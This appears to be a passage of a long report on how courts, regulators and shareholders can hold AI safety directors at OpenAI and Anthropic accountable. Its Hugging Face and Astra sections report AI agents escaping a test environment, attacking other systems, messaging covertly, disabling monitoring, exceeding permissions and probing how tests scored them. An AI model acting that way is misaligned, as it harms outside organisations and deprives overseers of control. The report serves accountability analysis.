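A court can make a safety director answer questions under oath if the director's decision is evidence in a lawsuit. The plaintiff has to claim an injury, a misleading promise, or a breach of duty to shareholders or a charity, because nobody can sue simply over a company approving a model too soon. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), testified about its work in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit.

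Most lawsuits settle or fail before anyone testifies at a trial, so much depends on how early a plaintiff can get hold of documents.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* called it the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks that OpenAI's models carried out. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, the commercial company (OpenAI Group PBC) and a hundred "Does", placeholders for defendants the state may identify later.

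California makes two claims against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. For the misleading statements, the state must prove that people were likely to believe something false, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive them. The second claim is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community, because the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value. To rule on that claim, a court would itself have to weigh the risks and benefits of OpenAI's testing, which courts seldom do in shareholder cases.

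Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. He also alleges that the company broke its internal policies. He cites OpenAI's report in October that agents working inside the company could disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI has told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though IBTimes UK cautions that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The company replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

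Neither claim alleges a breach of the memorandum that OpenAI signed with Bonta in October 2025. This is a little surprising because the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) presented OpenAI's concessions as ensuring that "safety will be prioritized". Bonta may have preferred to rely on laws that, unlike the memorandum, carry penalties and do not require him to prove what the nonprofit's directors were thinking.

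The case does not focus on the SSC either. The complaint's introduction blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" and doesn't mention the committee. But the committee's job includes overseeing how OpenAI develops models, and the committee belongs to the Foundation, which is a defendant, so the state could reasonably ask for its minutes and question its members about what they knew before July.

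Bonta has had trouble getting evidence without a lawsuit. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Such messages are unlikely to contain a safety director's reasons for a decision. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state. Now that the case is in court, the state can demand internal documents and sworn testimony, and a judge can punish a refusal.

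The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The state may count differently, for example by treating every misleading statement as a violation. It is also asking for OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct and for an order changing how the company tests models. Either would matter much more. As of early December, no court had ruled on any of this, and the state had named no individual as a defendant.

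### People who say a model hurt them

Injured people can challenge a safety decision more directly. In his *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Jacob Lee Irwin accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of deciding to "curtail safety testing" and rush ChatGPT to market. He says they knew the product would cause depression and psychosis in some users. Reuters counts more than 30 suits against OpenAI over one mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

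States can bring similar claims on the public's behalf. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over ChatGPT's effects on users, and the suit's ten counts include negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida and Irwin both named Altman personally. Neither is known to have sued a member of the SSC or the Safety Advisory Group, perhaps because the chief executive or his delegate makes the final decision on releases.

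A plaintiff who sues for negligence must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it acted carelessly, and that this caused the harm. The test is what a reasonable developer would have done, so good intentions are no defence. Nobody has settled how much testing is reasonable for a frontier model, so lawyers on both sides would probably argue from the company's own safety framework and from what its competitors do.

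If the company fails to get the case dismissed early, the plaintiff can usually demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. California judges sometimes excuse top executives from questioning if they have no special knowledge of the dispute, but a director who signed off on the model's release would have difficulty claiming to lack such knowledge.

### When shareholders blame the board

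Shareholders who think poor oversight has damaged their company usually sue in Delaware, the legal home of both OpenAI Group and Anthropic. They bring a derivative suit, in which they sue directors or officers on the company's behalf and any money they win goes to the company. A board normally decides whether its company should sue, so before shareholders can demand evidence from the other side, they must give specific reasons why at least half of the directors couldn't judge the matter fairly.

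The claim that best fits a safety failure comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that informs them of serious problems. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors break this duty if they utterly fail to set up such a system or consciously fail to monitor the one they have. Shareholders must prove bad faith, which is much worse than carelessness, and Allen thought this kind of claim might be the hardest in corporate law to win.

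For years judges dismissed nearly all such claims at the start. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that shareholders could get further when the failure concerned safety. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had received worrying test results, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Blue Bell argued that it followed food safety regulations and had inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court replied that this did not show that the board itself had tried to oversee the company's most important risk, and let the case go ahead.

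Boeing shareholders made a similar argument after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. They alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that managers reported to the board on safety only when they chose to, and that the board treated even the first crash largely as a problem for the company's reputation. In 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let their claim against the directors proceed. The case settled for $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to add a director with safety expertise.

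An AI developer with a working safety committee is in a much stronger legal position than Blue Bell or Boeing. Shareholders could not argue that the board had no system for overseeing safety, so they would have to show that directors saw a clear warning and knowingly did nothing. Three odd, unexplained test results would probably not be a clear enough warning, though thirty might be.

OpenAI's structure creates an extra difficulty for shareholders because Kolter owes his duties as a director to the Foundation, not to the commercial company in which they hold shares. A shareholder would have an easier time suing the commercial company's own directors, but they could point to the Foundation's committee as proof of oversight. No court has decided whether a parent's committee satisfies the subsidiary board's own duty.

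*McDonald's* (2023) extended the duty of oversight from directors to officers. Shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers must watch for serious problems in their own area and report them upwards. Shareholders still have to prove bad faith. Laster later dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the warnings.

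This ruling may fit Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer better than anyone on a board, since the officer's area is safety and includes seeing the evidence on each model. It is less clear whether a member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group counts as a corporate officer. Someone who found a serious danger and reported it to the board in writing would have done much of what the duty requires, even if the board ignored the warning.

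### Why careful mistakes are hard to attack

Delaware judges normally refuse to second-guess a business decision. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless shareholders disprove at least one part of this, the decision stands, even if it turned out terribly. The usual justification is that judges are not experts in business and directors who had to pay for every honest mistake would take too few risks.

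The business judgment rule protects directors only if they made a decision and took reasonable care in making it. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors lost its protection because they had agreed to sell their company after a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement. A safety committee that spent an afternoon on the twenty-six hacking results and questioned the testers would probably be protected even if it was wrong to approve the launch. The rule wouldn't protect a committee that never asked about hacking, because that committee would have made no decision about it.

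Courts also treat risk-taking differently from lawbreaking. After Citigroup lost billions of dollars on mortgages, Chancellor William Chandler held in 2009 that misjudging a business risk was not by itself a failure of oversight. A developer would rely on that case if its model hurt outsiders but the launch broke no law. But directors may not knowingly make a company break the law, even if doing so would be profitable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so a director who approved the launch without all forty tests, knowing that her framework required them, could lose the rule's protection. Vague frameworks therefore also make it harder for shareholders to sue.

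### What minutes can shareholders get?

The shareholder who sued Blue Bell first used Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law to inspect the company's records. His best evidence was that the board minutes recorded no regular discussion of food safety. To investigate wrongdoing this way, a shareholder needs some credible reason to suspect it but doesn't need a large holding.

Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Shareholders can now normally get minutes of board and committee meetings, the material directors received for their decisions, questionnaires about directors' independence, and a short list of formal documents. To get anything else, such as emails, they must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the particular records are essential. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest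 equivalent.

An Anthropic shareholder who met these conditions could therefore ask for the minutes of the company's safety and risk committee. The shareholder could probably get a memo the Responsible Scaling Officer had written about a model only if it had gone to the board or one of its committees. Messages between the officer and the testers, where doubts are most likely to appear, would normally stay private.

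Section 220 is much less useful at OpenAI. It lets shareholders inspect their own company's records and sometimes those of its subsidiaries, but the SSC belongs to the parent, the OpenAI Foundation, which is a nonprofit with no shareholders. Investors therefore probably can't get the committee's minutes unless the commercial company's board has copies.

Good minutes help a committee show that it had a working process, but they can also prove that its members saw a warning. A lawyer might therefore advise a committee to record that it discussed the hacking tests and leave out who was worried. Leaving out the names wouldn't help much in a lawsuit where the other side could question everyone who attended.

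### Can shareholders enforce a public benefit?

In Delaware, only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) for balancing mission and profit badly, not the other people the company affects. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2 per cent of the company. If it is listed, they need only 2 per cent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026 (Stokel-Walker), which made this kind of suit far cheaper to bring. An advocacy group with a wealthy supporter could now afford one. OpenAI is still private, and 2 per cent of it would be worth about $15 billion, based on Not For Private Gain's estimate of the Foundation's stake. Suing could soon become cheaper there too, since OpenAI is reportedly planning to list in 2027 or earlier (Not For Private Gain).

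A shareholder lawsuit would be hard to win. Directors meet the duty if they are informed, free of conflicts, and make a decision that a sensible person could approve. Shareholders who thought Anthropic had launched a model too early, or waited too long, would have to show that no sensible person could have weighed safety and profit that way.

OpenAI requires the directors of its commercial company to consider only the mission when they make safety decisions, so an email showing that one of them approved a model to please investors could be enough to prove a breach. Without such an email, the director could say that getting useful AI to people quickly serves the mission, and that would be hard to disprove in court. Investors also have little reason to enforce a rule that requires directors to ignore investors' financial interests. The Foundation could enforce it as the controlling shareholder,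 but many of its directors also sit on the commercial company's board.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are not directors, so they are a separate case. Under the trust's 2023 design, the company or a large enough group of long-standing shareholders could sue to enforce its terms. A court could then examine whether the trustees chose directors for proper reasons, but this would be a very indirect way to question a launch.

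### Suing a nonprofit's directors

A nonprofit has no owners, so an attorney general is normally the one who sues its directors. Rob Bonta in California or Kathy Jennings in Delaware would have to show more than a bad decision by the OpenAI Foundation's directors, because nonprofit directors who study a model honestly and misjudge it get much the same protection as business directors. The case would be stronger with proof that the directors had a commercial motive.

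Outsiders usually can't bring these cases themselves. Musk asked Bonta's office to join his suit, but it refused. According to PYMNTS, the office said he had not shown how joining would serve the public interest, and it worried that he wanted OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes, since a group he led had offered $97 billion for OpenAI. Musk continued without the state. His *First Amended Complaint* (2024) includes claims for breach of charitable trust, breach of fiduciary duty and self-dealing. Few critics of OpenAI helped found it or can pay for years of litigation, so these cases depend heavily on what two elected officials decide.

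### What changes when a company sells shares to the public

Anthropic's listing makes its statements about safety legally riskier. If its registration statement contained an important false statement about how it approves models, investors who bought the new shares could sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 without proving that anyone lied. The company would have almost no defence, but its directors could escape liability by showing that they had checked the statement with reasonable care. Investors normally could not use Section 11 to sue the trustees, who are not directors, or an officer who did not sign the registration statement.

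For later statements, investors would mostly rely on Rule 10b-5, the general federal ban on securities fraud. They would have to show that someone knowingly or recklessly made an important false or misleading statement, and that investors lost money when the truth came out. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to support a case, but "Our safety officer approves every release after all required tests" is specific enough, and it would be false if the officer had approved a release with fourteen tests missing. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, and its former chief executive $1 million, after the Securities and Exchange Commission accused them of misleading investors about the 737 MAX's safety.

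Under these cases, companies benefit to some extent from saying less. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that saying nothing about a subject does not by itself break the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who decides whether to release a dangerous model. Investors would struggle to show that this gap is fraud unless it made another statement in the document misleading.

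Investors also have to defeat the company's motion to dismiss before they can demand internal documents. They often begin with information from former employees and news reports. A safety director's reasons would become available only if investors already had good grounds for thinking the company had misled them.

### Keeping advice secret

A company can refuse to hand over confidential communications with its lawyers if they were made to get legal advice. This privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts. If a director told the company's lawyer that fourteen hacking tests were missing, she could keep that conversation private, but she would still have to say how many tests were missing if asked. Copying a lawyer into a discussion of test results doesn't make the discussion privileged.

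A difficult launch would produce many messages that mix legal and business advice, and judges have to decide how far privilege covers them. For example, a lawyer might advise in one email on whether SB 53 required the remaining tests and whether a nine-day delay was worth it. The company could try to withhold the whole email. Delaware courts sometimes let shareholders see privileged material for good cause, such as when the shareholders can't get essential evidence any other way.

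The company owns the privilege over its lawyers' advice, and the director can't waive it on her own. If her best explanation is that a lawyer told her the launch was legal, she may need the company's permission to say so. The company might refuse because disclosing the advice would hurt its defence in another case.

### Who pays?

Even a director who loses in court rarely pays damages personally. Delaware lets companies adopt an exculpation clause, which frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or knowingly breaking the law. Since 2022 the clause can also cover some senior officers, but it doesn't protect them from derivative suits. It may not cover a safety officer below the top rank.

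The company can also indemnify a director who acted in good faith, which means paying her legal costs and any damages she owes to an outsider. In a derivative suit it can pay her legal costs but generally not the damages, because she would owe those to the company itself. Insurance usually pays what the company can't, as it did in the Boeing settlement. In a search covering 1980 to 2005, the law professors Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found thirteen cases in which outside directors of public companies had paid with their own money.

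For most safety directors, a lawsuit is more likely to take up their time, disrupt their sleep and damage their reputation than to cost them money. They might spend days answering a hostile lawyer's questions about a meeting from two years earlier, which is still accountability by Bovens's definition.

### The Thursday launch in court

The table shows how these routes apply to the Thursday launch in two cases: the safety director approves it and criminals attack the hospital, or she blocks a model that was safe.

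| Who might sue | After the wrongful yes | After the unnecessary no |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | Negligence; needs proof that more testing would have prevented the attack | No claim, because nobody suffered an attack |
| An attorney general | Possible if the company misled the public about its testing or broke its framework | Very unlikely |
| Shareholders, over oversight | Weak if she studied the results; stronger if she knowingly broke the framework | Very weak, because she acted on a warning |
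| Shareholders of a PBC, over its mission | Possible but hard to win | Possible but hard to win |
| Investors, over public statements | Possible if the company had said that it finished its tests | Possible only if the company promised Thursday while knowing that it might not be ready |

The director's approval is much easier to challenge. The hospital was clearly harmed, and its lawyers could question her about the fourteen missing tests. But she could reasonably argue that the criminals chose to attack and that the missing tests might not have revealed the ability they used. If those tests covered something unrelated, the hospital could lose even if it proved she was careless.

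Shareholders would have more trouble with the same facts. The director had a process, looked at real results and made a judgment, so the business judgment rule would probably protect her. Their strongest evidence would be a framework that clearly required all forty tests and a message showing that she knew about the requirement. An attorney general would want the same two documents.

If she blocks the launch, investors may lose more money than the hospital would have lost in the attack. To challenge her in court, they would still have to show bad faith or a conflict of interest, such as owning shares in the competitor that was about to release its own model. At OpenAI, arguing that she cost the company revenue would hardly help them, because the mission-only rule forbids directors to consider revenue.

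A court would be most likely to examine the director's refusal if the company fired her for it. She could then sue for retaliation, particularly if she had warned managers that the launch would be dangerous or illegal. The company would have to explain why it fired her, and might well argue that she had misread the three odd results. She would then be explaining her decision under oath.

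## What have safety directors done so far, and how did outsiders find out?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has formally asked the company to delay a model at least twice. Outsiders know this because the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They learned of most other known pauses at frontier developers from company announcements, in which executives explain the decision but the safety director's role is unclear.

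### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman, November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Stokel-Walker describes an employee revolt and huge pressure from investors. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was returning as chief executive, and most of the directors who had voted him out were leaving.

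An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted Altman's dismissal. But the loss of trust did affect the board's ability to judge safety, because directors who doubt what management tells them can't put much faith in reassuring test results either. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted against Altman, testified by video in Musk's lawsuit that the board "did not have a high degree of confidence that we were informed", according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. She said the stakes were going to get a lot higher.

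The board had the legal power to choose the chief executive, but it could not stop employees from leaving or investors from paying them to continue their work elsewhere. A safety director who blocks a launch faces a smaller version of the same problem, because she needs the staff to stay and the investors to keep funding the company at least until it becomes clear whether she was right.

Not every safety decision would cause a revolt. OpenAI's employees might well have accepted a delay for another two weeks of tests, which is far less provocative than dismissing a popular chief executive with a brief explanation.

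OpenAI announced the dismissal the day it happened, but the directors' reasons came out much more slowly, first through the review and then, more than two years later, through testimony in Musk's lawsuit.

### Two delays that came out in court

The first model the SSC is publicly known to have reviewed was o1-preview, which OpenAI launched in September 2024. The committee looked at the company's safety criteria and test results before the launch, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*. It also finished a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards, and the company promised to adopt its recommendations, such as adding staff for round-the-clock security teams. OpenAI announced all of this itself. There is no sign that the committee's review of the model changed the launch.

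In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted or altered a release, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*.

Six months later, on 12 May 2026, he answered the question under oath. He testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the trial transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, and waiting for the answers had delayed the model. He also testified that OpenAI had not pushed back.

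Informal delays may matter more than formal ones. OpenAI apparently waits while the committee finishes its review, so a part-time member can slow a launch just by asking a good question. Kolter's mention of a "final review" also suggests that the committee routinely looks at models before release, which makes it less likely that OpenAI could launch an important model without the committee knowing. It doesn't prove that the company needs the committee's approval.

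Kolter's testimony leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. The committee might have caught a serious danger or wanted a few more days to read a long report. Outsiders also don't know how many models it reviewed, so they can't tell whether two formal requests is a lot.

The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI's management may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays management would accept. Musk was arguing that OpenAI's business had overwhelmed its nonprofit mission, so testimony about a nonprofit committee that could delay models helped OpenAI's defence. Being under oath gave Kolter good reason to be truthful, but the lawyers didn't need to establish whether each delay was wise.

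Other testimony was less flattering. Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, described the commercial company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety researchers, so he may have been speaking loosely. Still, that is an odd way to describe a nonprofit whose committee can halt a release. Kolter confirmed that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months before the trial. The committee probably requested at least one of its delays before those hires.

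Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she left at the end of 2024 after the company disbanded two safety teams, Courthouse News reported. It is unclear whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had any say in disbanding them.

The jury sided with Altman, and Musk plans to appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict does not settle whether the committee used its powers well.

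### The attack on Hugging Face

Two months after Kolter testified, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests before this happened. Most of the dates below come from Not For Private Gain, which drew on OpenAI's reports and news coverage.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
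|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchange messages on an improvised message board. A team at the company notices in May but does not understand the significance. |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to a test of hacking ability. They advise that stopping the test "was not required". |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server. OpenAI rebuilds it, which also wipes the message board. |
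| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| 11–13 July | Around 700 agents take part in the attack on Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack publicly. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible. It says the SSC will oversee its investigation. |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces new safeguards and slower training. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report. METR and Redwood publish their own. |
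| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run. |

The most important decisions were probably OpenAI's choices to let the tests continue on 27 June and to resume them on 7 July. Safety directors exist for decisions like these, but there is no public evidence that the SSC or the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the staff body that advises management on model risks, took part in either. In September, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier escapes.

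If nobody told the committee about the test, its members could not have questioned it. If they did know and accepted the advice to continue, they share some responsibility for what followed. It seems more likely that they weren't told, since the team that saw the message board did not recognise the danger and would have had little reason to alert the directors.

The committee could have helped before May by asking whether OpenAI's safeguards covered its own tests. OpenAI has acknowledged that the systems it uses to monitor models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The company had written publicly in March about the importance of monitoring models internally. Since the committee oversees safety processes, it might reasonably have asked for a list of where monitoring was switched off, and perhaps it did. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days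 before the attack, though nothing public connects the two.

#### What the outside investigators examined

METR and Redwood investigated the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration, and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the test would score them. These findings don't explain why people at OpenAI let the tests continue, which an outsider would need to know to judge a safety director.

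The only public information about the SSC's role in the investigation is OpenAI's promise that the committee would oversee it. There is no public sign that the committee has published any findings or recommended changes. It may have shaped the new safeguards of 18 August, but executives announced them.

Outsiders learned about the incidents from several sources. Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's researchers later revealed the message board. The investigation behind California's lawsuit revealed the number of incidents. According to NPR, OpenAI admitted about 80 losses of control to the state, more than it had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found independently.

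The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned behaviour, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It is not known whether the SSC heard about all these incidents before the state did.

The California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI's foundation seems to quote a member of the SSC. It cites a warning of "a meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon, which it attributes to current and former OpenAI employees. The wording matches a sentence that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee, published in September when he joined the foundation's board and the SSC.

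### Who held back Astra?

In 2026, OpenAI decided several times to slow work on its flagship model, Astra, and Astra's planned successor. In August, Astra seemed close to the "Critical" level for hacking, the higher of OpenAI's two danger thresholds. The company paused some of its training and testing until it could meet stricter security requirements. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said people would be unable to proceed with their work until then, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, and it began releasing the model two days later.

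It is not clear what the SAG recommended about Astra, whether management followed its advice, or what the SSC thought. Glaese is an executive, and her explanation shows that management enforced the pause but doesn't show who first wanted it.

In late September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites. The following week, it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reported its work to users. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between persisting with difficult tasks and staying within permissions. GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent, and OpenAI was not satisfied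 with the balance.

The Wall Street Journal broke the news that OpenAI had delayed its latest model, and OpenAI then confirmed it. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Neither NPR's report nor CBS News's mentions the SSC or the SAG.

Christiano had joined the SSC less than three weeks earlier, having written that developers could reduce risk by slowing development where necessary. No public evidence shows that he influenced the decision, and OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious. It had just admitted that its agents had visited government websites without permission, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

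OpenAI has come closest to linking these decisions to its safety directors in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which it published on 18 November, two days after California sued. The document cites the training pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra as examples of careful pacing, and says that a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. It adds that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. This wording leaves unclear whether both bodies examined GPT-6.1 Astra or only could have. It also gives the SAG a weaker role than OpenAI's own framework does.

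OpenAI may start keeping better records of such decisions. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it confirmed the GPT-6.1 Astra delay, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be "safety cases", evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that AI is harder to analyse. But if someone has to accept or reject such a document before training continues, it should become easier to find out who decided and what they had read.

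### Anthropic's officer, board and trustees

The best-documented decision by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer dates from May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It was the first model to require them, after testers found that it might help a novice make a biological weapon. Jared Kaplan, the officer at the time, shared such decisions with the chief executive, so he almost certainly took part. He also discussed the danger with TIME.

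On the same day, a journalist reported in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that Anthropic had dropped a 2023 promise to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. According to the article, the 2025 policy set broad thresholds for ASL-4 but left out the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision in October 2024. Anthropic explained the new safeguards clearly to the public, but the change to its earlier promise appeared in a marked-up document on its website and was not highlighted in the main version history.

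In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its policy further. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the 2024 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer were supposed to propose any changes, and the board had to approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

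If Anthropic followed that procedure, its safety officer helped to propose the weaker rule and the board accepted it. They may have had good reasons, since a company that pauses alone could let a less careful one take the lead. A safety director's job is to use judgement, and that judgement will sometimes favour fewer restrictions. The trustees' advice does not appear to be public.

#### The delays of November 2026

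On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying its next model. It had moved the first stage of training from November to January, at least six weeks later, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays". Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

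This pause has more evidence of work behind it than most. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects. The company also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and reported fixing more than 18,000 internal security problems. Both figures come from Anthropic itself.

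Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. He argued that the six-week delay was substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so the company may make up the lost time fairly quickly.

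WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei announced the delay and mentions no decision by the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust. The officer may well have been involved, since raising the standards for training is part of the job. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Someone will then have to decide whether Anthropic has met the new standards, and it will be informative to see whether Anthropic names that person.

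He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. That promise depends on the company's own beliefs and includes no test that a safety officer could apply.

The company's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. Other news may have moved the price, and investors may react differently to a longer delay. Still, a safety director arguing for a six-week delay can now cite a case in which the share price did not fall.

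Anthropic's trustees have not publicly removed a director or objected to a model. Their known decisions are appointments, which matter for the company's long-term direction but can't be linked to any particular delay.

### Did safety directors cause the delays?

Kolter's testimony is the only known public claim by a safety director from outside management that his committee delayed models. In the other cases, both companies might have paused even without safety directors, because management had its own reasons to do so. OpenAI needed to show that it could control its agents after a summer of embarrassing incidents, and Amodei had been calling for the industry to slow down since September.

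But safety directors may also have influenced decisions without leaving any evidence. An executive who expects the SSC to reject a model may hold it back before the committee meets. When a committee requests more data, the resulting delay looks like an ordinary one, and nobody outside OpenAI could have told the difference until Kolter testified.

Companies also have an incentive to publicise their pauses. On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for tighter controls on AI and pointed to their own voluntary pauses (Grande, 2026). Companies have much less reason to announce that they released a model despite a safety director's doubts. The SSC presumably allowed every major model that OpenAI has released since late 2024, but almost nothing about those decisions is public.

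Outsiders usually learn about failures from the people affected and from reporters. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies over the conduct of their AI agents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news reports that agents gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The news reports do not establish whether a safety director had seen the danger and accepted it.

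Employees could fill that gap, and Rob Wiblin argues that companies take criticism from staff seriously because they fear losing talented people. But employees who know what the SAG advised on Astra have had more reason to keep quiet since OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn, even if the firings were justified. Wiblin writes that the company gave each researcher a different, weak reason in simultaneous meetings, and later cited a larger breach of trust that it would not describe.

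Much of what is known about the SSC comes through Not For Private Gain, but its September update deserves some caution because one of its authors, Tyler Whitmer, is a lawyer for the advocacy groups in the November lawsuit. Anyone can check the update's quotations from Kolter's testimony against the transcript, but its suggestion that the nonprofit may be failing in its oversight is an opponent's interpretation of incomplete evidence.

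The public knows more about OpenAI's safety directors than about Anthropic's because Kolter had to answer questions in court, and no comparable trial has revealed the work of Anthropic's officer, board or trustees. This doesn't show that OpenAI's directors are more active. Until May 2026, the public had no evidence that OpenAI's committee had ever delayed a model either.

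## Does outside review strengthen or weaken a safety director's independence?

When OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) twice asked the company to delay a model, its members could reasonably expect their discussions to stay private. Since Zico Kolter's testimony in May 2026, they have known that a court can ask about those discussions. Knowing this might make members firmer with management, because a weak decision could embarrass them later. It might also make them say less in meetings.

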